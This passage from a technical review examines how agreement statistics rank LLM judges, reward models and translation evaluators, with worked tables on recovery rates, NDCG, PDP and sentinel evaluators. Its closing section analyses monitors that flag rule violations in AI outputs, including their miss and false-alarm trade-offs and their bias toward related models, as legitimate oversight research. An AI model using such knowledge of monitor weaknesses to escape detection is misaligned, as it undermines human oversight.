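GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and tied 66.5% of the pairs. On the roughly 30% of pairs where neither it nor the reference had a tie, the two agreed 67.6% of the time. Counting each of the other pairs as half right, as a coin flip would be on average, reduces agreement to 55.2%. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers tied for first place, so the selection depended partly on chance.

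Asking a judge to compare two answers directly produces far fewer ties. Landesberg tried both methods on the same 7,000 pairs, again with GPT-5:

| Method | Pairs tied | Agreement on untied pairs | Agreement, ties count half | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

Direct comparison beats separate scoring by 6 points on untied pairs and by 20 points when ties count. The 6-point lead understates its advantage because the two methods leave out different pairs. Separate scoring leaves out most pairs as ties, probably including many of the closest ones, while direct comparison picks a winner in nearly all of them. On 3,662 pairs that GPT-5 scored equally but the reference did not, its direct comparisons were right 78.5% of the time. All these figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the 7,000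 pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

The results for choosing among four answers conflict. On 3,741 prompts with only some of the comparisons available, combining them raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%. But in two smaller tests where the judge compared every pair, direct comparison recovered less than separate scoring: 12.3% against 26.2% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and 68.6% against 79.8% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. If the sampling error grows as expected from the main experiment, these rates have standard errors of about 8 and 12 points, so the apparent losses may be noise. The gap between GPT-5's 79.8% here and its 21.0% in the main experiment is too large to be noise, so something else about the tests must differ.

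Breaking ties helps only if the tie-breaker carries information. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores for each answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Adding answer length to the calibration raised recovery by 2.6 points on average, because length broke many ties, but lowered agreement on untied pairs by 3.7 points.

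The direct comparisons suggest that coarse scores caused much of the loss, at least for pairs. Landesberg argues that coarse scores are not the whole problem, because rounding the scores to 20 levels left recovery and the share of ties essentially unchanged. This is weaker evidence than the direct comparisons, because GPT-5 was already using only about 20 levels and the rounding removed almost no detail.

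### Five judges in a different order

Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For these five judges, pooled correlation is a better guide to selection than within-prompt correlation, though the two differ on only one pair. Ranking the judges by pooled correlation gives the same order as ranking them by recovery, while ranking them by within-prompt correlation reverses Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. Claude Sonnet 4 has the higher recovery and pooled correlation but the lower within-prompt correlation.

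This weakens part of the case against pooled correlations. The main experiment still shows that a pooled correlation can make a judge look much more useful for selection than it is. But people can still choose the right judge using an inflated figure, and in this table they would do so every time. Judges that were good at comparing answers to the same prompt also tended to be good at recognizing which prompts got poor answers.

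The swap is too small to be strong evidence. The two judges differ by 0.05 in within-prompt correlation and 4.1 points in recovery rate. Judging by the confidence intervals in the main experiment, the standard errors with 500 prompts are about 0.05 and 3.5 points. Landesberg treats the pattern across the five judges as descriptive only.

A within-prompt correlation might not match recovery because it reflects how well the judge scores all four answers, while recovery depends only on which one the judge puts first. In Landesberg's tests, within-prompt correlations between 0.27 and 0.30 went with recovery rates from 2% to 30%. Those tests used different prompts, reference scores and numbers of answers, and the smallest had only 24 prompts. Even so, a team that plans to use best-of-n selection would do better to measure recovery on its own data than to infer it from either correlation.

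### From benchmark accuracy to training results

*RewardBench 2* tested whether reward models that score higher on its benchmark also do better at best-of-n selection. Each of 113 reward models picked one of 16 answers by Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open chatbot, to each question from seven standard tests. The chatbot's average test score with a given reward model had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with that reward model's benchmark score. The researchers deliberately chose a weak chatbot because stronger ones gave too many correct answers for the choice to matter much. The correlation may therefore be little help in predicting how well reward models select among a strong chatbot's answers.

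Training is a harder test. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a chatbot generates answers, receives scores from the reward model, and gradually changes to earn higher ones. *RewardBench 2* reports PPO results for 17 reward models, again starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which scored 54.1 before this training. These are four of them:

| Reward model built on | Benchmark score | Chatbot with best-of-16 selection | Chatbot after PPO |
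|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The two chatbot columns come from different sets of tests, so scores can only be compared within a column. The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at selection, but training with it barely improved the chatbot. Nine reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all produced chatbots scoring between 59.5 and 60.7. All nine came from the same model family as the chatbot, and their training data covered the prompts used in PPO. The five reward models that lacked one of these matches did worse, despite benchmark scores of 65.6 or more.

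Whether the benchmark appears to predict PPO results depends on which correlation coefficient is used. Across the 17 models, Pearson's r is 0.72 and Spearman's ρ is −0.04, both calculated from the published figures. Most of the Pearson correlation comes from the reward model that scored 6.1, which the researchers had deliberately trained on reversed preferences. Without it, r falls to 0.21. The benchmark can therefore identify a terrible reward model, but its ranking of the others is almost no help in choosing which one to train with. For best-of-n selection, Spearman's ρ over the same 17 models is 0.79.

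*RewardBench 2* cites two earlier papers that raised doubts about accuracy as a predictor. Xueru Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, examined whether accuracy on benchmarks correlates with downstream performance. Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found that training results also depend on how widely a reward model's scores vary across the chatbot's answers to the same prompt.

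Accuracy doesn't measure this second factor because it depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that scores four answers 5.01, 5.02, 5.03 and 5.04 is just as accurate as one that scores them 2, 4, 6 and 8, and best-of-n selection would pick the same answer with either. In training, however, the size of the differences matters, and the first model rewards the chatbot almost equally for all four answers.

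### Choosing a statistic to validate a benchmark

Researchers who validate a benchmark also have to choose an agreement statistic. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can identify the answer that suits a particular user. The researchers checked whether six reward models' accuracy on the benchmark predicted their results in best-of-16 selection. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.92 by normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a statistic from search-engine research, but 0.26 by Spearman's ρ.

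Both numbers describe the same two rankings:

| Reward model | Rank by benchmark accuracy | Rank by best-of-16 results |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 2 | 5 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 4 | 4 |
| InternLM2-20B | 5 | 6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 6 | 2 |

The model that came last on the benchmark was second best in use. Spearman's ρ penalizes this heavily, but NDCG hardly does, because it gives most of its weight to the top model. In Ma and colleagues' version, the six models are worth 63, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1 points, from best to worst in use. Each model's points are divided by log₂(position + 1), where position is its place in the benchmark's ranking. The total is then divided by the highest possible total:

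NDCG = (63/1 + 3/1.58 + 15/2 + 7/2.32 + 1/2.58 + 31/2.81) / 94.6 = 0.92

Putting the best model first earns 63 of the 94.6 points, and the score would be 0.90 even if the other five were in the worst possible order. A random ranking averages 0.70 and a completely reversed one scores 0.50, so 0.92 is much less impressive than it would be on a scale that starts at zero. The two older benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used for comparison scored 0.66 and 0.70, about the same as a random ranking.

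The paper concludes that its benchmark reliably orders models across the whole range of quality. A Spearman correlation of 0.26 from six models doesn't support this, since about a third of random rankings would do at least as well. The result for PPO, 0.37, isn't much better. The paper also reports narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, based on hundreds of answer pairs, but these don't address the main source of uncertainty, which is that there are only six models.

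NDCG is a reasonable choice for a developer who wants to find the best reward model and doesn't care about the order of the others. The benchmark did put the right model first, although a random ranking would also do so one time in six.

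## How to test whether a statistic ranks evaluators correctly

Nobody knows the true ranking of evaluators, so researchers can't check an agreement statistic against it. Instead, they test for properties a good statistic should have, such as giving similar rankings on different data or placing a deliberately weakened evaluator near the bottom. Each test relies on an assumption, and a statistic can do well on one test and badly on another.

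### Stability

Gao and colleagues measured the stability of twelve statistics (three coefficients under four groupings) in two ways. The first, discriminative power, shows how clearly a statistic separates evaluators. For each pair of evaluators, a permutation test estimates how often a gap in correlation as large as the observed one would arise if the two evaluators' scores were interchangeable. Discriminative power is the average of these p-values over all 496 pairs, so lower is better. For the second, ranking consistency, they split the items into two random halves, ranked the 32 evaluators on each half, and calculated Kendall's τ between the two rankings. They averaged τ over 1,000 splits, and higher is better.

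These are some of the averages over their 30 datasets:

| Grouping and coefficient | Discriminative power | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, Pearson | 0.107 | 0.774 |
| Pooled, Kendall | 0.125 | 0.753 |
| Per item, Pearson | 0.128 | 0.768 |
| System averages, Pearson | 0.136 | 0.698 |
| Per system, Pearson | 0.168 | 0.653 |
| System averages, Kendall | 0.381 | 0.486 |

Pooled Pearson comes first on both measures, but its lead in ranking consistency is tiny. Its τ of 0.774 means 88.7% of evaluator pairs are in the same order in both halves. The figure for per-item Pearson is 88.4%, a difference of one or two pairs out of 496.

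The test assumes that a stable ranking is more likely to be right. An unstable statistic is of little use on a small dataset, but stability alone is weak evidence that a ranking is correct. For example, ranking evaluators alphabetically would give a perfect ranking consistency of 1. Both halves of each split also contain the same systems, so ranking consistency doesn't show whether a ranking would hold for different systems.

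Gao and colleagues also tested how each statistic responds to finer scores. They averaged between one and ten GPT-4-Turbo ratings of each output, which increases the number of possible scores. They expected the correlation with human scores to rise at least until the evaluator had as many possible scores as the humans, which is 13 on SummEval, where three people rate each summary from 1 to 5. Kendall's τ and the statistics based on system averages hardly changed, which they count as a failure to meet expectations. But the statistics based on system averages may have had little room to improve, because averaging over many items already removes most of the rounding error in a system's score. The Kendall results may also hide the benefit of finer scores, because they use τ_b, which can rise when an evaluator produces more ties.

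### Evaluators that can't see what they need

A sentinel evaluator lacks information that the job requires, so a sound statistic should rank it low. Perrella and colleagues introduced sentinels to check WMT's rankings. They found that WMT's procedure favored evaluators trained to imitate human scores, in addition to favoring continuous scores. They also warned that leading evaluators may rely on spurious correlations in their training data. For example, an evaluator might learn to mark down every long sentence.

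DiIanni and Deutsch examined three sentinels in the WMT 2024 English–German data, all trained on human scores from earlier years. One uses only the source sentence, one only the reference translation, and one only the translation being scored. The source-only and reference-only sentinels must give every translation of a sentence the same score, so their scores can't show which of two translations is better.

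Pooled Pearson, which came first in both of Gao and colleagues' stability tests, nevertheless ranks the source-only sentinel 13th of 26 evaluators, with a correlation of 0.262. The sentinel doesn't use the translation at all, yet it ranks above CometKiwi (0.229), a neural evaluator that compares the translation with the source, and above YiSi-1 (0.202) and BLEU (0.149).

The two results are compatible, and one may help explain the other, because an evaluator that recognizes difficult sentences will do so in any random half of the data. A statistic that rewards this ability can therefore produce very repeatable rankings. Per-item Pearson gives the source-only sentinel no credit, and it was almost as stable in Gao and colleagues' tests. Giving up pooling thus seems to reduce stability only slightly, although most of their datasets were not for translation and the loss could be larger at WMT.

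Sentinel tests assume that the information withheld from the sentinel is essential to the task. This is clearly true of the source-only sentinel when the task is to compare translations of the same sentence. It is less true when an editor is looking for sentences to check, because the editor can use the source sentence's difficulty as a clue.

The correct rank for the translation-only sentinel is harder to determine. The sentinel can detect ungrammatical or awkward wording, which does lower MQM scores, but it can't detect whether the translation has the right meaning. It should rank below good evaluators that see the source, but nobody can say exactly how far below. If every translation in a dataset had the right meaning, a high rank might be correct.

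### Pairwise Difference Pearson

Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), DiIanni and Deutsch's own statistic, correlates differences between scores for the same item. For each item j, take every ordered pair of systems i and k and calculate

Δh = h_ij − h_kj and Δm = m_ij − m_kj

Then put the differences from all items into two long lists and calculate a single Pearson correlation. Each pair of systems appears twice, once with each sign, so both lists average zero and the formula becomes

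PDP = Σ Δh Δm / √(Σ Δh² × Σ Δm²)

DiIanni and Deutsch prove that replacing the scores in a list with all their pairwise differences leaves Pearson's r unchanged. Applying the same algebra to each item shows that PDP equals r_within, the within-item component of a pooled correlation, as long as every item has outputs from the same number of systems. For the source-only sentinel, every Δm is zero, so the formula gives 0/0, which DiIanni and Deutsch count as 0.

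PDP also differs from per-item Pearson, which calculates a correlation for each item and gives all items equal weight. Suppose one sentence has four translations with human scores of 0, 0, 0 and −0.1, because the last has a misplaced comma. Another has scores of 0, 0, 0 and −25, because the last is garbled. An evaluator matches the human scores on the second sentence exactly, but on the first it scores the translation with the comma error 0.1 points above the others instead of 0.1 below. Its correlation is −1 on the first sentence and 1 on the second, so per-item Pearson is 0. PDP is above 0.99, because the small score differences in the first sentence add almost nothing to its sums.

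On the English–German data, the translation-only sentinel ranks sixth under acc_eq (which counts correct orderings and correct ties) and 16th under PDP. Switching from acc_eq to PDP also lowers it from 12th to 21st on Japanese–Chinese, but raises it from tenth to seventh on English–Spanish. DiIanni and Deutsch consider the English–Spanish result less reliable because so many of the translations received perfect human scores. Those perfect scores are a good reason to discount small differences in acc_eq, but they don't explain why PDP ranks the sentinel so high.

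The artificial evaluators that each detect one category of error provide another comparison. These are Spearman correlations across the 23 categories:

| Property of the error category | acc_eq | PDP |
|---|---|---|
| Average penalty per error | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Number of errors | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Total penalty points | 0.90 | 0.88 |

PDP gives more credit for detecting a few severe errors, and acc_eq for detecting many mild ones. DiIanni and Deutsch argue that PDP is better because the average penalty for an error reflects how much annotators care about it. But the two statistics are about equally good when error categories are weighted by total penalty, which is what each category contributes to the human scores.

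PDP can give too much weight to severe errors. The artificial evaluator that detects only the 39 garbled translations out of thousands has a PDP of 0.459. It would have ranked first, because XCOMET, the best real evaluator on the same data, has 0.443. acc_eq has the opposite problem and gives too much weight to punctuation errors.

DiIanni and Deutsch acknowledge that PDP is sensitive to outliers. They corrupted a copy of the human scores in four ways and measured how far each statistic fell, as a share of the fall that random scores would cause. PDP and pooled Pearson fell least under random noise, but a single extreme score lowered them more than it lowered per-item Pearson or acc_eq. DiIanni and Deutsch accept this weakness because researchers can often find extreme scores by inspecting the data and clip them.

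The other two kinds of corruption test for bias. Adding a random amount to all the scores for a sentence affected only pooled Pearson, as expected. Adding a bonus to all of one system's scores affected PDP and pooled Pearson least, and DiIanni and Deutsch count this in the two statistics' favor because system-level statistics exist to catch such bias. That argument holds only if someone also calculates a system-level statistic. A judge that unfairly favors one model's answers is a bad choice for picking between models' answers to the same prompt, and a statistic that the bias barely affects would not reveal the problem.

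### Human scores as evaluators

Suppose that a different group of people scores the same translations again. If people judge translations better than programs do, a sound statistic should rank this second set of human scores above every automatic evaluator. DiIanni and Deutsch tried this with two additional rounds of MQM scores for the WMT 2023 English–German data. Here are the results next to those for the 2024 sentinels:

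| Statistic | Source-only sentinel, of 26 | Translation-only sentinel, of 26 | Repeated human scores, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Pearson | 13th | 10th | 1st and 4th |
| Per-item Pearson | 25th (shared last) | 11th | 9th and 15th |
| acc_eq | 25th (shared last) | 6th | 5th and 8th |
| PDP | 25th (shared last) | 16th | 1st and 2nd |

The tests measure different things. Pooled Pearson ranks the human scores high but also rewards the source-only sentinel, while per-item Pearson does the opposite. PDP does best throughout, although its inventors chose the tests. Its advantage is smaller on the 2023 Chinese–English data, where the automatic evaluator XCOMET-Ensemble comes first under both PDP and acc_eq, and one human round rises only from seventh under acc_eq to fifth under PDP.

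A low rank for human scores doesn't prove that a statistic is wrong, because some programs may now agree with the chosen human scores better than another person does. Proietti and colleagues provide evidence for this. On WMT's 2020 data, acc_eq ranked two repeated sets of human MQM scores first and second for both English–German and Chinese–English. The English–German sets had accuracies of 58.9% and 56.8%, compared with 51.7% for BLEURT-20, the best automatic evaluator. In 2023, the same statistic ranked repeated human scores below several newer evaluators. Better evaluators could explain the change without any fault in acc_eq.

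Human scores also vary in quality. Proietti and colleagues found that, of three extra sets of MQM scores for the 2023 English–German data, two were in the fifth and sixth rank groups under acc_eq and one was in the 14th. A test that uses only one extra set could therefore make the same statistic look good or bad, depending on which set it uses.

Shared annotators can also distort the comparison. If the same person contributes to both the standard and the scores under test, the agreement between the two will be too high. Proietti and colleagues removed this overlap by keeping only segments for which they could assign the annotators to separate groups. This left fewer segments, which is partly why their 2023 English–German comparison was so small. DiIanni and Deutsch don't describe such a step, so their human ranks may be somewhat too high under all four statistics.

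Proietti and colleagues point out that an evaluator that outranks a person may only be matching the scoring habits of the particular people who set the standard, not judging translations better. They cite a team that achieved exceptionally high agreement by training an evaluator to match individual raters. They consider it premature to claim that evaluators have reached human parity, and recommend harder test sets and several human scores per translation. In the 2024 English–Spanish data, the translation-only sentinel performed as well as a set of human scores under soft pairwise accuracy and better under acc_eq. This suggests that those translations differed mainly in minor points of style and grammar, so they would be a poor test of whether an evaluator can assess meaning.

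### Meaning or style

Which evaluator ranks first also depends on which translation systems are in the data. MQM scores combine penalties for errors in adequacy (how well a translation conveys the source's meaning) and fluency (how natural and grammatical it is). The penalty that varies more between systems has more influence on the human ranking, so evaluators that are good at detecting that kind of error do better.

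Here are two sets of three imaginary systems, with average penalties for each kind of error:

| System | Adequacy penalty | Fluency penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| D | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| F | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

Ranking systems A, B and C by their totals gives the same order as ranking them by adequacy. An evaluator that detects only adequacy errors therefore orders every pair correctly, while one that detects only fluency errors orders every pair incorrectly. Among D, E and F, the results are reversed. Both cases use the same scoring scheme and agreement statistic.

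Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) found in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* that WMT data resemble the first set. Across five datasets from 2023 and 2024, the variance of systems' adequacy penalties averaged 0.36, compared with 0.12 for fluency penalties. The human ranking agreed with a ranking based only on adequacy for 96% of system pairs, and with one based only on fluency for 76%.

Shayegh and colleagues attribute this to two causes. The first is that annotators may consider adequacy errors more serious, which the researchers accept as expert opinion. The second is that WMT's systems happen to differ more in adequacy than in fluency, which depends on which systems took part. To offset this second cause, they created artificial systems by rearranging existing translations. One consists of the most adequate translation of each sentence, another of the second most adequate, and so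 on. They made a similar set for fluency and evaluated the evaluators on the two sets together.

This reversed the order of two evaluators. The figures below are system-level pairwise accuracies averaged over the five datasets, with ranks among 13 evaluators. Shayegh and colleagues trained this version of MetricX themselves, and AdequacyX is a similar model trained only on adequacy errors.

| Evaluator | Original systems | Artificial systems |
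|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi XXL | 0.889 (1st) | 0.805 (7th) |
| MetricX | 0.862 (7th) | 0.833 (3rd) |
| AdequacyX | 0.881 (4th) | 0.847 (1st) |

Shayegh and colleagues attribute the reversal to CometKiwi XXL's stronger focus on adequacy. AdequacyX doesn't fit this explanation well, because it is meant to measure only adequacy, yet it rises to first place. Something else about the artificial systems may also have affected the ranking.

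Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, argue that sorting translations by quality makes each artificial system's scores unrealistically uniform, which distorts the p-values in soft pairwise accuracy. They also argue that a difference in variance isn't necessarily a bias. If real translation systems differ mainly in adequacy, the data should too, but nobody knows the true distribution of systems.

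They therefore let the user choose the balance. Their parameter β is the variance of the adequacy penalties divided by the sum of the adequacy and fluency variances. It is 0.94 for systems A to C above and 0.06 for D to F. To reach a chosen β, they give each real system a weight w and count each pair of systems in proportion to the product of its two weights. They use the weights closest to equal that produce the chosen β.

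They tested this method with evaluators whose order is partly known. They took a real evaluator and moved its system scores towards the human scores in small steps. Each version should rank above the one before, so the share of neighboring pairs that a meta-evaluation puts in the right order measures how well it works. In a similar series, they removed the part of the evaluator's system scores that the human scores don't explain. Reweighting largely preserved performance on both series as long as the weights stayed fairly even, while the setups with artificial systems did worse on at least one.

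This test is more direct than most because the correct ranking is known. But that ranking is correct only if closer agreement with the human scores is an improvement, so the test can't reveal problems with those scores. The test also compares only versions of one evaluator, and a statistic could rank those correctly but still unfairly favor one kind of evaluator over another, for example when one gives decimal scores and the other gives round numbers.

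When Shayegh and Kazemi varied β, several versions of MetricX and XCOMET changed places on the 2023 Chinese–English data, but the ranking stayed largely stable on the 2024 English–German data. They chose these datasets to illustrate both outcomes, so the results don't show how common such changes are. A given β doesn't mean the same thing in different datasets. Shayegh and Kazemi suggest that users write a few pairs of translations in which one is slightly more adequate and the other slightly more fluent, decide which they prefer, and adjust β until the meta-evaluation gives higher ranks to evaluators that agree with those preferences.

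Controlling β doesn't make rankings stable in general. Shayegh and Kazemi found that removing systems at random still changed the ranking of evaluators, and that the balance between adequacy and fluency was not the main reason.

### Telling a reversal from noise

When two statistics rank evaluators differently, it helps to check whether the rankings really conflict before asking which is right. If evaluator A narrowly leads B under one statistic and narrowly trails B under another, either lead might disappear with new data.

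*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) compares ways of measuring the uncertainty in a correlation. A bootstrap repeatedly draws items, systems or both from the score tables at random, with replacement, and recalculates the correlation each time. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval.

To find out which works best, they split a dataset's systems and items in half, calculated an interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. A good 95% interval should do so about 95% of the time. For correlations of system averages on three summarization datasets, these were the results over 1,000 splits:

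| What the bootstrap resamples | TAC 2008 | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Systems only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

Resampling only the items makes a result look much more certain than it is, because a different set of systems can change the correlation even more than a different set of items. This is another reason to be cautious about ranking consistency, which varies only the items.

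The better intervals are wide. For ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences, the interval for the system-level τ on SummEval runs from −0.09 to 0.84. With a τ of 0.84, ROUGE-2 would order 92% of system pairs correctly, while with −0.09 it would do slightly worse than guessing.

Two evaluators' confidence intervals can overlap even if one is reliably better, because both scored the same outputs and so share some of the noise. It is better to test the difference between them directly. Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which Gao and colleagues later used to measure discriminative power. The test puts both evaluators' scores on the same scale. Each shuffle then randomly swaps their scores for individual outputs and recalculates the gap between their correlations with human judgments. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a larger gap than the original.

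Deutsch and colleagues chose the permutation test for its power, meaning how often it detects a difference that really exists. They compared ROUGE-1 with versions of it that used only part of each summary and so should be worse. The permutation test detected the difference most often. Williams' test, long popular in translation research, almost never did, at least at the fairly low correlations typical of summarization. On WMT's 2019 German–English data, where correlations averaged about 0.9, Williams' test found 81 significant differences among 231 pairs of evaluators. When they lowered the correlations to an average of 0.6, it found three.

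A test should also be judged on its false positives, because one that called every difference significant would have perfect power. Swapping individual scores makes significance too easy to reach when the scores are averaged by system. Each shuffled evaluator gets about half its scores from A and half from B, so with many items the two have nearly the same average for every system, and the gap between them shrinks towards zero. Almost any actual gap between A and B then looks significant, even with only five systems. A significant result shows that A and B differ on these systems, but it is weak evidence that they would differ on new ones.

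A bootstrap over both systems and items is the safer way to test a reversal. Each round draws one sample and calculates both statistics for both evaluators on it. The reversal is well supported if A leads under the first statistic in at least 95% of rounds and B leads under the second in at least 95%. If A leads in 99% of rounds under the first but B leads in only 80% under the second, the data favor A under the first statistic but don't settle which evaluator leads under the second. With acc_eq, each round also needs a new tie threshold. It should also leave out pairs that compare a system with a duplicate of itself, since these would count as correct ties for every evaluator.

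Searching for reversals can also produce false positives. With 32 evaluators there are 496 pairs, and if no evaluator were really better than any other, about 25 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. Deutsch and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 496 pairs the threshold becomes about 0.0001, and a permutation test would need at least 10,000 shuffles to measure a p-value that small. A researcher who names two evaluators and two statistics before looking at the results doesn't need the correction. Anyone who finds a reversal by searching a large table should check whether it also appears in another year's data.

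## Choosing an evaluator to oversee AI systems

The choice of evaluator depends on what a team will do with the scores, so a reversal doesn't settle it, even if the reversal holds up on new data. According to the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, researchers commonly choose a statistic to fit the form of the judgment, such as kappa for categories and Pearson or Spearman for continuous scores. Rao and Callison-Burch also start from the scale, and recommend a weighted kappa for ratings from 1 to 5. Matching the statistic to the scale rules out some poor choices, but the same pass/fail verdicts can serve several purposes, and a judge that suits one may be bad for another.

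| Use | What has to be right | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | The order of their average scores | Soft pairwise accuracy, on models of similar quality |
| Choosing among answers | The answer that comes first | Recovery rate, on the team's own prompts |
| Estimating how often a model breaks a rule | The rate, or the difference between two rates | Both error rates, and phi |
| Flagging single outputs | The balance of misses and false alarms | Expected cost, or violations caught for a given number of alarms |

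The last two uses are typical of a monitor, an evaluator that checks another AI system's outputs for violations of a rule.

### Two monitors

Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs break a rule. Monitor A catches 40 of them and raises 10 false alarms, while Monitor B catches 90 and raises 200.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Phi | 0.56 | 0.52 |
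| Precision | 80% | 31% |
| Recall | 40% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.70 | 0.94 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, which is the share of acceptable outputs that the monitor does not flag. B scores higher on balanced accuracy and recall, while A scores higher on the other four statistics. Accuracy is the least useful of them here, since a monitor that never flagged anything would score 99.0%, which is higher than B's score.

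The choice between A and B depends on how much more harmful a miss is than a false alarm. B catches 50 more violations than A and raises 190 more false alarms, so B is better if a miss is more than 190/50 = 3.8 times as harmful. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as ten, A's errors total 60 × 10 + 10 = 610 units and B's total 10 × 10 + 200 = 300. If a miss counts as only two, the totals are 130 for A and 220 for B. The team doesn't need to know the exact ratio, only whether it is above 3.8. It almost certainly is for a monitor that looks for leaked passwords, but may not be for one that looks for a slightly rude tone.

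Accuracy and balanced accuracy each fix how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm. Accuracy counts them equally. Balanced accuracy divides misses by the 100 violations and false alarms by the 9,900 other outputs, so one miss lowers the score as much as 99 false alarms. This ratio depends on the share of violations in the data, not on how harmful a miss is. If 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs were violations, one miss would count as much as 9 false alarms.

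The break-even ratio also depends on how common violations are. With the same error rates but only 10 violations among the 10,000 outputs, a miss would have to be about 38 times as harmful as a false alarm for B to be worthwhile. If half the outputs were violations, B would also be more accurate, by 94% to 70%. A team that adds extra violations to its test set should therefore recalculate the counts using the violation rate it expects in use.

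The number of alarms staff have time to check can also change the answer. If they can check only 50, they would find 40 violations among A's alarms, but only about 16 in a random 50 of B's. They would find more with B only if they could check about 129 alarms or more. If the monitors output scores instead of verdicts, the team can set the thresholds so that both raise the same number of alarms, and then compare how many violations each catches.

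### Estimating how often a model breaks a rule

Developers also use judges to measure how often a model breaks a rule, and then compare the rates of different models. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that balanced accuracy is the right statistic for choosing such a judge. Let x be the true share of a model's outputs that break the rule. TPR, the true-positive rate, is the judge's recall, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. The judge then flags a share

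y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × x

If the judge has the same error rates on two models, the lone FPR cancels when you subtract one measured rate from the other:

Δy = (TPR − FPR) × Δx

The factor TPR − FPR is Youden's J, a statistic from 1950 for rating medical tests. It is the fraction of the true difference that appears in the measurements. J equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so the two always rank judges identically. Neither changes with the share of violations in the test set, unlike accuracy, kappa and F1.

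Monitor A has a J of 0.40 and monitor B has 0.88. If two models break the rule in 1% and 2% of outputs, A reports 0.5% and 0.9%, while B reports 2.9% and 3.8%. B preserves much more of the difference, as the formula predicts. But its estimate for the first model is almost three times the true rate, so a good J doesn't make a judge's raw rates believable. The team can correct them by solving the equation for x:

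x = (y − FPR) / J

This correction works only if the team knows the false-positive rate precisely. If it estimated B's rate of 2% from 1,000 acceptable outputs, the standard error would be about 0.44 percentage points. The correction would raise that to about 0.5 points, half of the 1% the team is trying to measure.

J also leaves out noise. B's false alarms vary at random from sample to sample, which makes its measured rates less certain than A's. With 10,000 outputs from each model, the difference between 1% and 2% comes to about 3.4 standard errors for A and 3.5 for B. For a small difference between models, the size of the measured difference relative to its noise is proportional to

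J / √[y(1 − y)]

At a given violation rate, an evaluator's signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a small difference in violation rates is proportional to phi. At a rate of 1%, A has a slightly higher phi, and B would need about 16% more outputs to detect the same difference. Balanced accuracy makes B look much better than A, but B has no advantage for this purpose.

The same calculation casts doubt on one of the two real cases Collot and colleagues use to support balanced accuracy. In that case, 200 of 1,000 outputs were violations. One judge caught 50 of them with 20 false alarms, and the other caught 40 with none. The first has the higher balanced accuracy (0.61 to 0.60), and they call it the better judge. But phi is 0.35 for the first and 0.41 for the second, so detecting a small difference between models would take about a third more outputs with the first. In the other case, with 83 violations,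 the two judges' phi values are almost equal (0.427 and 0.423), while one judge has higher accuracy and the other has higher balanced accuracy.

Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations in which they used each statistic to choose one of three judges to rank five models. Balanced accuracy led to the judge that ranked the models best in 75.2% of simulations, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes), 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. They did not test kappa or phi. They drew the judges' error rates evenly from 0 to 100%, and the models broke the rule in 1% to 50% of outputs. Most of those judges would be far too inaccurate to use, so the result is weak evidence about which statistic to use when choosing between two good monitors for a rare violation.

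The cancellation in the derivation fails if a judge's error rates differ between models, as Collot and colleagues acknowledge. For example, judges can favor outputs from related models. If monitor B wrongly flagged 2% of one model's acceptable outputs and 3% of another's, its flag rates for the two models would differ by almost one percentage point even if both broke the rule equally often. No single agreement statistic calculated on pooled outputs would reveal this, so a team should estimate both error rates separately for each model it compares.

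### When more than one rating is acceptable

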